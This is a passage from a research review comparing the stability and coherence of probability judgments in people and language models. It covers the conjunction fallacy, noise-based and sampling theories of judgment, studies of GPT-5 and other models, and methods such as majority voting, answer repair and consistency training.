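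This gap is persistent, but it may not be incoherence. The question about a tract gave the tract's land area but not its number of block groups, while each question about a block group gave that block group's land area. Someone who saw only one question at a time could sensibly give estimates that don't add up, because each estimate is based on different evidence. When Shah and colleagues told three models the number of block groups, the gap shrank for two of them but didn't disappear. Potash's questions avoid most of this problem, because the model sees the same records every time.

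### Noise in yes-or-no answers

Taking the majority answer to yes-or-no questions doesn't always remove the noise. If the examiner uses an odd number of runs, the coin-flipper's majority answer to each question about Ann, Bob and Cat is itself a coin toss, so a quarter of its sets of three majority answers will be contradictory, however many runs there are.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that varying choices aren't irrational in themselves, but an examiner needs a standard for how large a majority counts as a preference. The same applies to beliefs. Suppose the examiner attributes a belief only if at least 15 of 20 runs agree. The coin-flipper will then appear to hold a contradictory set of three beliefs less than once in 50,000 tests, while the yes-sayer will do so every time.

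The examiner also has to decide what kind of variation to allow. In one model of choice, the agent has a single ordering and makes random errors, each with a probability below one half. In a second model, the agent makes no errors but its ordering varies, as the shuffler's does. The shuffler with three orderings says yes to each question two thirds of the time, which contradicts the first model but fits the second. For three people, the second model requires only that the shares of yes answers add up to between 1 and 2. The shuffler's shares meet this requirement because they add up to 2, but the yes-sayer's add up to 3 and so don't fit the model.

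This choice can make a large difference. *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* reported an experiment in which 30 people chose between lotteries, with 20 repetitions of each pair, and used a numerical index to classify 18 of them as having circular preferences. In a commentary on the paper, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) reanalysed the data by comparing each person's choices with several models of noise. They found that 14 people's choices fitted a model without circular preferences, and only seven people's best fitted one that allowed them. The other nine people could not be classified, even with 200 choices each.

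Chawla and colleagues used a stricter test when they ruled out the possibility that language models' choices reflect a single ordering plus random errors. If each option has a fixed score and the errors are independent, a model that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C at least as strongly as it prefers either A to B or B to C. For example, a model that chooses A over B in 70 percent of runs and B over C in 80 percent should choose A over C in at least 80 percent.

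### A protocol for testing credences

1. Choose the related questions and the rule that connects them before collecting any answers. Give every question the same background information.
2. Write eight wordings of each question. Vary the phrasing and the order of the information, keep the answer format the same, and have two people check that the meaning hasn't changed.
3. Ask each wording three times, always in a fresh session. This gives 24 answers per question.
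4. For each wording, average the three runs and calculate the gap between the related answers.
5. Ask the whole set of questions together in one session, several times, as a separate test.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, recommends six to ten wordings and warns that near-identical ones conceal the effect of wording. Using several wordings is also a better use of a limited number of answers than repeating one. With $W$ wordings and $R$ runs of each, the variance of the average answer is

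$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{W} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{WR},$$

where $\sigma_w$ is the variation between wordings and $\sigma_r$ the variation between runs. More runs reduce only the second term. If $\sigma_w$ is 0.04 and $\sigma_r$ is 0.03, 24 runs of a single wording leave an uncertainty of 0.040, while three runs of each of eight wordings leave 0.015.

In Kishore's simulated data, running one wording five times raised the reliability of a model's ratings from 0.74 to 0.78, while running four wordings once each raised it to 0.84. A few runs are usually enough for accuracy too. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found in *AIA Forecaster* that averaging forecasts helped most up to about five runs, and they chose ten.

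If each answer has independent noise of 0.05, then 24 answers per question will detect a true conflict of 0.04 about 80 percent of the time. Detecting a conflict half as large with the same reliability takes four times as many answers.

The examiner should then make four comparisons:

- *Runs of the same wording* show how much the answer varies by chance.
- *Averages for different wordings* show how much the phrasing matters, once the examiner has allowed for the variation between runs.
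- *Gaps between related questions* show whether a conflict persists. With eight wordings, the 95 percent interval is the mean gap plus or minus about 0.84 times the standard deviation of the eight gaps.
- *Separate sessions and a single session* show whether the agent can make its answers fit when it sees all the questions together.

An interval that excludes zero indicates a persistent conflict, but a test of 100 rules will produce about five such intervals by chance even if the agent is coherent. If the interval includes both zero and conflicts large enough to matter, the result is undecided, and the examiner needs more wordings. Otherwise there are four possible outcomes:

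| | No sizeable conflict persists | A conflict persists |
|---|---|---|
| Answers are stable | One answer represents the agent's credence well, though it may be wrong. | More runs won't help. Check that the questions gave the same evidence, then treat the credences as incoherent. |
| Answers are unstable | Use the average as the agent's credence, and don't rely on a single answer. | Averaging will reduce the conflict but not remove it. Report the noise and the persistent part separately. |

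GPT-OSS-120B belongs in the top right for the prompts that Andrews and Sarkar repeated, because 95 percent of its answers were identical in all five runs and averaging barely reduced the conflict. In Potash's study, Haiku is the clearest example of the bottom right, with the most noise and the largest persistent part. GLM is closest to the bottom left, but its interval extends to 0.25, so the result is undecided for an examiner who considers a gap of that size important.

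## Comparing people with language models

People also contradict themselves and change their answers, and psychologists have measured both for decades. An examiner can compare a language model's results with theirs, provided that the people and the model took the same test.

### The conjunction fallacy

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described an outspoken woman named Linda who, as a philosophy student, cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. When people ranked statements about her by probability, more than 85 percent put "Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller", even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Rating "A and B" as more likely than "A" is called the *conjunction fallacy*.

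The format of the question made little difference. According to *Irrationality in humans and creativity in AI*, 82 percent of people still committed the fallacy when they rated each statement on a scale from 1 to 9. The average rating was 3.5 for "bank teller" and 5.6 for "feminist bank teller".

Some people may take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist, in which case their ranking is reasonable. But Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments* that most studies designed to rule out this reading still found the fallacy.

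Resemblance can't fully explain the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people commit it because they judge by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller. But *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2016) describes an experiment by Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen that combined statements about two different people, for instance that Linda is an active feminist and that a man called Bill plays jazz in his spare time. Nobody can resemble that combination, yet the fallacy was just as common. It was also common in questions about aliens on imaginary planets, for which people had no stereotypes.

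The conjunction fallacy is more common with some questions than with others. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 58 percent of people thought that a randomly chosen Mr F. was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the person over 55 was instead an unrelated Mr G., only 29 percent made the mistake. Across other sets of questions, rates have ranged from below 10 percent to about 85 percent.

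### Asking people twice

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported on Americans who had answered the same policy questions in interviews two years apart. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side both times. If everyone had answered by flipping a coin, 10 in 20 would have done so.

Experts also give different answers to the same question. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe judges at a wine competition who tasted the same wines twice and gave only 18 percent of them the same score. Stein Grimstad and Magne Jørgensen (2007) asked seven software professionals to estimate how long various tasks would take, and repeated six of the tasks without telling them. Each person's two estimates for the same task differed by 71 percent on average.

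A person's second answer can contain new information. In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people to guess the answers to factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, an effect they called "the crowd within". An immediate second guess helped about a tenth as much as someone else's guess, and a second guess three weeks later helped about a third as much.

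For probabilities, the best evidence comes from *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, in which Sundh, Zhu and colleagues analysed four experiments. People judged the chances of various kinds of English weather or of future events such as an early general election, and answered every question three times. Their answers varied most when their average was near the middle of the scale. The fitted curves imply that when a person's answers to a question average 50 percent, their standard deviation is 17 to 26 percentage points, depending on the experiment, compared with 7 to 9 points when they average 10 percent.

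### How noise can bias coherent credences

In 1992, John Zaller and Stanley Feldman suggested that people answer survey questions from whatever considerations happen to come to mind. Costello and Watts have a mathematical theory of probability judgments along these lines. They assume that a person recalls some past episodes, checks whether the event happened in each, and reports the share in which it did. If the checking were perfect, the reports would average out to the person's underlying credence $p$. But the person misreads each episode with a small probability $d$, so the average report is

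$$(1-d)\,p + d\,(1-p) = (1-2d)\,p + d.$$

The first term covers episodes in which the event happened and the person noticed, and the second covers those in which it didn't happen but the person thought it did. Misreading lowers high credences and raises low ones, because someone who remembers mostly rainy days has more chances to mistake rain for sunshine than sunshine for rain.

Here are some coherent credences and the average reports they produce when $d$ is 0.1:

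| Statement | Credence | Average report |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| A and B | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| A or B | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| B but not A | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Every report is biased. But by the rules of probability, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) equals zero, and for the reports it comes to 0.34 + 0.58 − 0.26 − 0.66, which is also zero. This works for any $d$ and any coherent credences. Replacing each probability by its average report gives

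$$(1-2d)\,[P(A)+P(B)-P(A \text{ and } B)-P(A \text{ or } B)] + (d+d-d-d) = 0.$$

The bracket is zero because the credences are coherent, and the four $d$s cancel because two have a plus sign and two a minus sign. Costello and Watts found that when people's answers are put into this equation, the result averages very close to zero.

The biases don't cancel when the numbers of plus and minus signs differ. P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B) should also be zero, but the reported probabilities give 0.34 + 0.42 − 0.66 = 0.10, which is $d$. An expression with two more plus signs than minus signs averages $2d$.

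This complicates the search for persistent incoherence. In the earlier example of the rain forecaster, noise was as likely to raise a report as to lower it, so averaging removed it. Here averaging doesn't remove the pull towards the middle, so an examiner would record a persistent conflict of 0.10 in someone whose underlying credences are coherent. The examiner can look for the pattern of 0, $d$ and $2d$, but it isn't conclusive, because someone who answers 0.5 to everything produces the same pattern with $d$ at its maximum (0, 0.5 and 1). Costello and Watts also acknowledge that a rival theory, in which people estimate "A and B" by taking a weighted average of their probabilities for A and for B, predicts zero for the first equation.

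Noise can also produce the conjunction fallacy when the credences in A and in "A and B" are close together, as they were for the rain forecaster. That explains why the fallacy was more common when Mr F. himself was over 55. Older men have more heart attacks, so the probability of both is closer to the probability of a heart attack alone. But in this simple version the average report for "A and B" is never above the average report for A, so at most half of people should commit the fallacy, whereas more than 85 percent did in Linda's case.

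Costello and Watts therefore add that people make more errors with conjunctions, because they have to check two things. In experiments where people estimated the proportions of coloured shapes they had just seen, error rates of 0.05 for single features and 0.09 for combinations fit best. Suppose someone's credence is 0.07 that Linda is a bank teller and 0.05 that she is a feminist bank teller. With those error rates, the average reports are about 0.11 and 0.13, so most people with these credences would commit the fallacy.

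The extended theory matched fallacy rates for 29 conjunctions in another study with a correlation of 0.95. The program that produced this fit could search for a suitable underlying probability for each conjunction, which makes the correlation less impressive. Even so, the program reached only 66 percent for the conjunction with the highest observed rate, 84 percent. Noise also can't explain every case. People asked about four pages of a novel estimated that more seven-letter words ended in "-ing" than had "n" as their sixth letter, although all the words in the first group belong to the second. Words ending in "-ing" are easier to think of, so the sample was biased.

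### A correction for small samples

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, explain the same pull towards the middle as a sensible correction. Suppose you remember throwing a ball at a coconut once and knocking it off its stand. The share of successes in your memory is 1, but it would be rash to conclude that you always succeed. On their theory, someone who recalls $x$ successes in $N$ episodes reports

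$$\frac{x+\beta}{N+2\beta},$$

as if they had also seen $\beta$ extra successes and $\beta$ extra failures. With $\beta = 1$, the estimate after one successful throw is 2/3.

The average report is the same as in the noise theory, with $d$ equal to $\beta/(N+2\beta)$. But the two theories differ about whether the bias is a fault. Costello and Watts hold that people make mistakes when they consult their memories, while Zhu and colleagues hold that people read their memories correctly and give up some coherence for accuracy. After the one successful throw, the estimates would be 2/3 for hitting the coconut, 2/3 for hitting it and knocking it off, and 1/3 for hitting it without knocking it off. The last two should add up to the first, but they add up to 1.

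The theories also predict different patterns in repeated answers. If someone regards an event as impossible but misreads their memories, they will count a different number of false successes each time, and their answers will vary. If they count correctly and then apply a correction, the count will always be zero and they will always give the same answer, perhaps 8 percent. Sundh and colleagues found in all four experiments that answers varied less near the ends of the scale than the noise theory predicts. They concluded that people correct for small samples and use only about three to seven episodes per judgment.

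The pattern was clear for the groups but for only 76 of the 323 individuals, which Sundh and colleagues say is expected with three answers per question. Powell (2023), in *Comparing Probabilistic Accounts of Probability Judgments*, reanalysed data from Zhu and colleagues and came to the opposite conclusion. After allowing for people's habit of rounding to the nearest 5 or 10 percent, he found that errors in reading the samples explained the data better.

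### Too much probability to go round

Huang and colleagues collected a much larger set of judgments shortly before the 2020 US presidential election. They asked 1,451 Americans to make 78 judgments each about whether Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win particular states, alone and in combination. Neither theory explains these judgments well.

Under both theories, the average reports for an event and its opposite add up to 1, because the upward and downward pulls are equal. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, reanalysed the answers of 553 of these people. The sum of each person's probabilities for Trump and for Biden in the same state differed from 1 by 0.25 on average. This average proves little by itself because it counts sums above and below 1 alike. If single answers vary as much as they did for Sundh and colleagues,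 noise would produce an average difference of 0.20 to 0.29 for credences near the middle of the scale.

The results for pairs of states are harder to explain. Two states can split between two candidates in four ways, and the probabilities people gave for the four should add up to 1, but the totals were off by an average of 1.25. The errors must have been mostly upwards, because a total can't fall short of 1 by more than 1. Both theories predict an average total of $1 + 2d$, which is about 1.2 with realistic values of $d$ and at most 2, even for someone who knows nothing and answers 50 percent every time. Inattention might account for part of the excess, since someone who left all the sliders near 55 percent would have a total of about 2.2.

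Huang and colleagues explain such answers with a model based on the probability rules of quantum theory. The model doesn't require the brain to be a quantum computer. It represents a state of mind as an arrow and each answer as a direction, and the probability of an answer is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and that answer's direction. Answering one question turns the arrow, which changes the probabilities for the next question.

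Suppose that "feminist" is 20 degrees from someone's state of mind about Linda and "bank teller" is 80 degrees away, on the same side. The probability of "bank teller" is $\cos^2 80°$, or 0.03. If the person first considers whether Linda is a feminist, the probability of yes is $\cos^2 20°$, or 0.88. A yes moves the state of mind to "feminist", which is 60 degrees from "bank teller". The probability of "bank teller" is now 0.25, and the probability of both is 0.88 × 0.25, or 0.22. So "feminist bank teller" gets a higher probability than "bank teller", but it can't get a higher one than "feminist" because it is a fraction of 0.88.

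But people often rate a conjunction above both of its parts, an error called a double conjunction fallacy. Huang and colleagues' version of the model adds a noisy sampling process, which allows for double fallacies and for totals other than 1. It predicted the judgments better than Zhu and colleagues' theory did. In a follow-up, Huang and Busemeyer found that it also did better than the noise theory on some further equations, although it had limitations. People who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether they stop to check an intuitive answer, committed fewer fallacies.

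No theory has won, but they agree that an incoherent report needn't come from incoherent credences. The same caution applies to language models.

### Older models made similar errors

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA 2. They used 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics and society, and combined the answers into equations like those above. The models' errors resembled people's: they were near zero when the plus and minus signs balanced, larger with one extra plus sign, and larger still with two. Answers to repeated questions also varied most in the middle of the scale. The larger models were more coherent and less variable.

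Zhu and Griffiths conjecture that training a model to predict the next word may lead it to combine the question with prior expectations, much as people do in the theory of Zhu and colleagues. The similar variation in people's and models' answers is weak evidence for this, because answers that average close to 0 or 1 cannot vary much, whatever process produces them. The errors are more informative because they remained when Zhu and Griffiths set the temperature to 0, which means that random sampling of words cannot have been their main cause.

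### GPT-5 and the 2020 election

Imannezhad and colleagues gave OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 the same 78 questions about the election. In each of 553 sessions, they told the model to answer as a person with the age, sex, education and home state of one of the original participants.

| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average miss, two candidates in one state | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average miss, four outcomes in two states | 1.250 | 0.00108 |
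| "A and B" rated above at least one part | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| "A and B" rated above both parts | about 22% | about 0.1% |
| "A or B" rated below at least one part | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| "A or B" rated below both parts | about 23% | about 0.1% |

GPT-5's probabilities for Trump were 82 points higher than for Biden in Missouri and 39 points lower in Michigan, so it didn't avoid the conjunction fallacy by answering 50 percent to everything. It committed the fallacy even less often, in 12.9 percent of cases, when Imannezhad and colleagues asked about an unnamed Democrat and Republican in 2028, so knowing the result can't be the only reason it did well.

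The nearly perfect totals are weaker evidence about GPT-5's credences than they seem. In each session, the model could see its previous seven answers, and the first six questions asked about each candidate's chances in each of three states. So when it gave its second answer about a state, it could see the first and subtract it from 100. People also answered these questions close together, and their answers still didn't add up to 100, so the comparison is fair in this respect. But it doesn't show what GPT-5 would have answered in separate sessions, where Filbry and colleagues found many more conflicts in other models.

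Credences can also add up to 1 and still be incoherent. Suppose a model gives Biden a 5 percent chance of winning Missouri and Trump 95 percent. For Missouri and Ohio together, it gives 6 percent to Biden winning both, 2 percent to Biden winning only Missouri, 32 percent to Biden winning only Ohio, and 60 percent to Trump winning both. Each set adds up to 100 percent, but the model gives Biden a higher chance of winning both states than of winning Missouri, which is a conjunction fallacy.

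Imannezhad and colleagues argue that GPT-5's errors fit the original quantum model, which allows single fallacies but no double ones. Part of their evidence is that sessions with more conjunction fallacies also had more disjunction fallacies ("A or B" rated below A or below B). The correlation was 0.97 for GPT-5 and 0.03 for people. GPT-5's correlation has a simpler explanation. "Trump wins Ohio or Missouri" is the opposite of "Biden wins both". If GPT-5 makes those two add up to 1 as well, then whenever it rates "Trump wins Ohio or Missouri" below "Trump wins Ohio", it must rate "Biden wins both" above "Biden wins Ohio". Each disjunction fallacy would then be matched by a conjunction fallacy about the opposite statements, which would also explain why the two rates in the table are almost the same.

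Some of the remaining fallacies could be noise. If a model thinks that Trump will almost certainly win one state, his chance of winning both that state and a second is nearly equal to his chance of winning the second alone. A variation of one percentage point in the model's estimates can then make winning both appear more likely.

### A crowd of people and a crowd of runs

*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) compared the spread of people's answers with that of models' answers. The researchers adapted 210 questions about everyday events from an existing test of common-sense reasoning. One question was how likely it is that traffic was worse than usual if there was an accident on the highway. Between 25 and 30 people answered each question once, on a scale from 0 to 100. Eight reasoning models answered each question 30 times.

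The models' answers almost never varied as much as people's. Answers from Google's Gemini 3 varied less than people's on all 210 questions. Models also rarely gave answers near the middle of the scale, and they agreed with people least on the questions people were unsure about. In a smaller test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 typically gave the same number in all 30 runs.

Kamath and colleagues tried several ways to increase the variation in the models' answers. When they raised the temperature, the models often began to produce endless random text before their answers became as varied as people's. Telling a model to answer as a different person each time had little effect. Pooling the answers of all eight models brought the distribution closer to the human one, but the answers of a new group of people were still much closer.

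These results don't show that a model is more stable than a person. The people in the experiment answered each question only once, so some of the variation between them came from lasting differences of opinion.

A better comparison is with people who answer the same question repeatedly. In the experiments that Sundh and colleagues analysed, a person's answers near the middle of the scale had a standard deviation of at least 17 percentage points. The language models' forecasts of whether cancer drug trials would be completed had a median standard deviation of about 2 points. This suggests models are steadier than individual people, but the questions were different, and the models' median includes forecasts near 0 and 100, which vary less.

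### Why the patterns differ

People and models can give similar answers for different reasons. A person has one memory that lasts across conversations. It may supply only a few examples at a time, which makes answers vary, but it also preserves earlier answers. Vul and Pashler's participants gained more from a second guess after three weeks, probably because they had forgotten their first guess by then and had to think again.

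People also want to appear consistent, to others and to themselves. In 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported asking Californian householders to put up a large, ugly sign about safe driving. Of those who had received no earlier request, 17 percent agreed, compared with 76 percent of those who had already agreed to display a small sign on the same subject. A common explanation is that the second group had come to see themselves as people who support such causes. Someone who has taken a position in public has a similar reason to repeat it and to make other answers fit it.

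A language model in a fresh session has no earlier answers to remember or defend. Its training text comes from many authors, who disagree with each other and often contradict themselves. A model that only imitated this text would probably give many different answers. But developers then train the model further, rewarding answers that people or automated checks prefer, and this can concentrate the probability on a single answer. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI showed that the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers matched its accuracy closely before this further training and less well afterwards.

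This would explain how a model can be very stable and still incoherent. Training may favour one answer to each question without making the answers to different questions fit together. GPT-OSS-120B gave almost the same forecasts in every run, but those forecasts still conflicted with one another. In a person, memory and pride reduce both instability and incoherence, although people can also keep conflicting beliefs by never using them on the same occasion.

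None of the experiments above tests these explanations directly. To test the effect of training, researchers could put the same questions to a model before and after its developers train it towards preferred answers. If the explanation is right, the model's answers should gain more in stability than in coherence. To test the effect of memory, researchers could give some people and some models access to their earlier answers and withhold it from others.

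### Making the comparison fair

A comparison of stability needs the same number of answers from the person and the model. Suppose each gives an unusual answer 1 percent of the time. An examiner who asks the person once will probably never see it, but an examiner who runs the model 1,000 times will almost certainly see it, about ten times on average. The model will seem less stable even though both are equally stable. Pairwise agreement, the share of pairs of answers that match, avoids this problem because its expected value doesn't depend on the number of runs. Here it is about 98 percent for both, but the examiner has to ask the person at least twice to measure it.

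A model can look more coherent than a person just because the examiner averaged its answers. The average of 24 runs contains much less noise than a single human answer. The examiner should compare single answers with single answers, or average the same number of answers from each.

Researchers should score each person's answers separately before pooling them. A group can accept contradictory statements by majority vote even if each member is consistent, like the three judges in the contract case. Averaging can also hide contradictions. If one person's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 1.3 and another's add up to 0.7, their average total is 1, as it should be.

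Imannezhad and colleagues told GPT-5 to play people of different ages, sexes and education levels, but found no clear effect of these traits on how often it committed either fallacy. Their 553 sessions were therefore closer to 553 runs of one model than to 553 participants. If the roles had changed the answers, that would have shown how GPT-5 plays different people, and an examiner couldn't have counted the changes as instability. Roles are useful for studying how well a model imitates a population, but an examiner measuring the model's own consistency should leave them out or use the same one throughout.

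The comparison also depends on the conditions under which people and models answer. The original participants gave quick, intuitive estimates, as instructed. GPT-5 received the same instruction but worked at its default level of reasoning, which may be more like giving a person scratch paper and extra time. An examiner who wants to know which adviser to trust could reasonably let both work as they normally would and report the time and tools each used. But one who wants to know whether people and models think alike would have to limit both to quick answers without notes.

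To compare people and models directly, an examiner could ask 100 people and several models the same 20 related questions twice, one at a time and in random order. The people would answer again after three weeks, when they have forgotten most of their first answers, and the models would answer every question in a fresh session. The change between each respondent's first and second answers would measure stability. Comparing the conflicts within each set of answers with those that remain after averaging the two sets would show how much incoherence comes from noise.

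## Making a model more consistent, and checking what improved

Asking all the related questions in one prompt takes the fewest resources of any way to make a model's answers consistent. It nearly eliminated GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, but it doesn't help when users ask related questions on different days or in separate sessions. The other options, roughly in order of the resources they need, are to take a vote over many runs, correct the answers after the model gives them, and train the model further.

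### Majority voting

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced majority voting for language models in 2022 to get better answers from step-by-step reasoning. If a model answers yes in 70 percent of runs, the majority answer across 11 runs is yes about 92 percent of the time. Two such votes give the same answer about 86 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for two single runs.

Voting makes answers more stable but does little to make them consistent with one another, because the program counts the votes on each question separately. Salla and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 sets of questions about a case file. Its answers were consistent in 60 percent of the sets with one run per question and in 63 percent with a vote of 20 runs. Voting can even create contradictions, as with the shuffler with three orderings and the judges in the discursive dilemma. If the model answers the whole list of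 questions in each run, the program can instead keep the most common complete set of answers. That set is consistent if each run is consistent, but with a long list, hardly any two runs will give the same set.

Majority voting can also make a model's mistakes more consistent. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 40 percent of runs and the same wrong answer in the other 60 percent. A majority vote over 11 runs is wrong 75 percent of the time, and a vote over 101 runs is wrong about 98 percent of the time.

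Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, examined votes that went wrong, using public records of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answering questions in batches of 50. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult four-option science questions, and others from AIME, a mathematics competition with open answers. If all the GPQA questions had been equally hard for the model, a vote of 50 would have been wrong less than 1 percent of the time in three of the four sets of results. The votes were actually wrong 42 to 60 percent of the time.

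To find out why the answers in a wrong batch agreed, Zhang and colleagues ran a simulation. For each question, they used the model's other batches to estimate how likely it was to give each answer, then drew 50 independent answers with those probabilities. This reproduced 81 to 93 percent of the agreement on GPQA, so most of the agreement there requires only that the model favours one wrong option. On AIME the simulation reproduced 59 to 78 percent. When they also let the probabilities vary from batch to batch, the simulation produced more agreement than the real batches had.

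For five open-weight models, the simple simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement on both tests. Zhang and colleagues collected these models' answers by a different procedure, so they can't tell whether the models or the procedure caused the difference. Agreement is still some evidence that an answer is right. It distinguished right votes from wrong ones with scores between 0.61 and 0.85, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

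### Correcting answers after the fact

*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* proposes a repair method alongside its benchmark. An entailment judge checks a model's answers for contradictions, and the system then revises the answers to remove them. The model needs no further training. Across 17 models, the share of consistent answer sets rose by an average of 6.6 percentage points, and for GPT-4o it rose by 19.7. Accuracy on individual questions rose by an average of 2.8 points.

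The gain in accuracy could account for most of the gain in consistency. Assume that a model's errors are independent and that a set counts as consistent only if every answer in it is right, which seems the likelier definition. Raising accuracy from 83.0 to 85.8 percent then increases the share of consistent sets by about 6.7 points. From a starting accuracy of 70 percent, the same improvement adds about 4 points. The result is therefore good evidence that comparing answers catches mistakes, but weaker evidence that the remaining mistakes are any more consistent with one another.

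Salla and colleagues use their solver instead of a judge, and run it after each answer. If it finds a contradiction, it picks out a small group of conflicting answers, and the model tries to revise one of them, starting with the latest. After two failed attempts, the latest answer becomes "unknown". *LogicVault* works similarly, but has an extra step for revising stored beliefs when the facts have changed.

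With this repair, DeepSeek-R1's answers were consistent in 94 percent of sets. Answering this way took about 1.55 times as long as answering directly, while voting took 2.75 times as long. The 94 percent is high partly because the system accepts a revision only if the solver finds it consistent. The repair and the score also rely on the same kind of translation into logic, so a faulty translation can leave a contradiction unrepaired and uncounted. Accuracy was about the same with the repair (85 percent) as when the model reasoned once without it (84 percent).

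A repair can also change a correct answer instead of the mistaken one. Macaw's three answers about sparrows become consistent if the program changes one of them to "a sparrow isn't a bird". Using the model's confidence to choose which answer to change helps only if the model is less confident when it is wrong.

For credences, the corresponding repair is to move them to the nearest coherent ones. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, tried this with a small Qwen model. Accuracy rose from 52.7 to 61.2 percent for pairs of a statement and its negation, but fell from 50.0 to 46.8 percent for pairs that expressed the same statement in two ways. The fall is compatible with Staffel's point that such moves always bring credences closer to the truth. Suppose a model has credences of 0.55 and 0.35 in two wordings of a true statement. Changing both to 0.45 reduces the total squared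 error from 0.625 to 0.605, but leaves both credences on the wrong side of 0.5, where previously only one was.

All these corrections apply only inside the system that makes them, so someone who asks the model the same questions directly will still get the old contradictions.

### Training on groups of answers

Developers normally train a model by scoring each answer separately, so the training never detects a conflict between two answers. In their position paper, Pres and colleagues propose to score answers in groups. For related questions $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ and the model's answers $y_1, \ldots, y_n$, training should increase

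$$\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(x_1, \ldots, x_n,\; y_1, \ldots, y_n)\right],$$

where $\phi$ is, for example, 0 if the answers fit together and −1 if they don't.

How a model's answers should fit together depends on how the questions are related. Changing "Is Ann taller than Bob?" to "Is Bob shorter than Ann?" should leave the answer the same, which mathematicians call *invariance*. Changing it to "Is Bob taller than Ann?" should reverse the answer, which is an example of *equivariance*. If the model learns that Bob has outgrown Ann, all three answers should change. Training for invariance alone could produce a model that says yes to everything, because such a model never changes its answer when someone rewords the question.

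This approach is attractive mainly because it often needs no answer key. Pres and colleagues argue that recognising a conflict between two answers is easier than producing the right answer, so a language model can do much of the scoring. They accept that too much consistency could make a model rigid when its answers should depend on context. They also recommend combining the consistency objective with ordinary training, because a model can be consistent and still give useless answers.

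### Credences that drift and settle

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had models answer the same multiple-choice question many times in one session, with all their earlier answers in view. Let $\theta_n$ be the probabilities that a model gives to the options after $n$ answers. The sequence is a *martingale* if

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_{n+k} \mid \text{the first } n \text{ answers}] = \theta_n,$$

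that is, if the model's expected future probabilities always equal its present ones. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.6. If it answers A, the probability rises to 0.7, and otherwise it falls to 0.45. The expected next value is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.45, or 0.6, so this step fits the definition. If the probability instead stayed at 0.6 after the other answers, the expected value would be 0.66. The model would be drifting towards A in a predictable way, although repeating a question provides no new evidence.

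When Llama 3.1 8B answered a common-sense question repeatedly, its average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues reduced this drift by first collecting a few answers in the ordinary way and putting these "seed answers" into the prompt. They also fine-tuned Llama and OLMo 3 7B so that the probabilities for early answers matched those for answers up to five steps later. This reduced drift further, including on two sets of questions that they hadn't used for training.

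Kim and colleagues' accuracy figures cast doubt on their description of the settled probabilities as the model's true belief. Without seed answers, Llama's accuracy on the common-sense questions was 50 percent after repeated answering, compared with 78 percent when it answered once in the ordinary way. With five seed answers, its accuracy returned to 78 percent, and the fine-tuned model did about as well.

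The effect on calibration was mixed. With five seed answers, the average gap between the fine-tuned model's confidence and its accuracy was smaller than for ordinary answers on all three sets of questions (0.067 instead of 0.107 on the common-sense questions). With one seed answer, the gap was larger on two of the three. The method compares a model's answers to the same question, so it mainly improves a kind of stability. A model that ignored its earlier answers would pass this comparison perfectly, whatever it said about related questions.

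### Training against Dutch books

Dragonevskiy offers a reason why ordinary training leaves conflicts between contexts. Suppose half of the training texts come from an author who asserts p and half from one who denies it, and that a text's style identifies its author 80 percent of the time. A model that predicts these texts as well as possible will give p a probability of 0.8 after a question in the first style and 0.2 after one in the second. A bettor who sells the model a bet on p at 0.80 and buys it back at 0.20 gains 0.60 whether or not p is true. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model already correctly predicts what the author would write, but the user wants to know whether p is true.

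His remedy is to add the bettor's guaranteed profit, as a penalty, to the quantity that training reduces. In the main experiments, the bettor could bet on a statement and its negation, or on the same statement in two question formats, one Russian and one English. A control model received the same training on facts without the penalty.

The first attempt made Qwen2.5 1.5B far more coherent, but two of the four trained models did no better than chance on questions that required a chain of comparisons. Training had pushed some models to give every statement a credence of 0.5. Others had extreme credences that were consistent with one another but had little to do with whether the statements were true. The bettor can't profit from either kind of model, so the penalty can't correct them.

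Dragonevskiy then added a second penalty, the squared difference between the model's credence and the truth, for statements whose truth was known. The table shows the averages for ten models of each kind.

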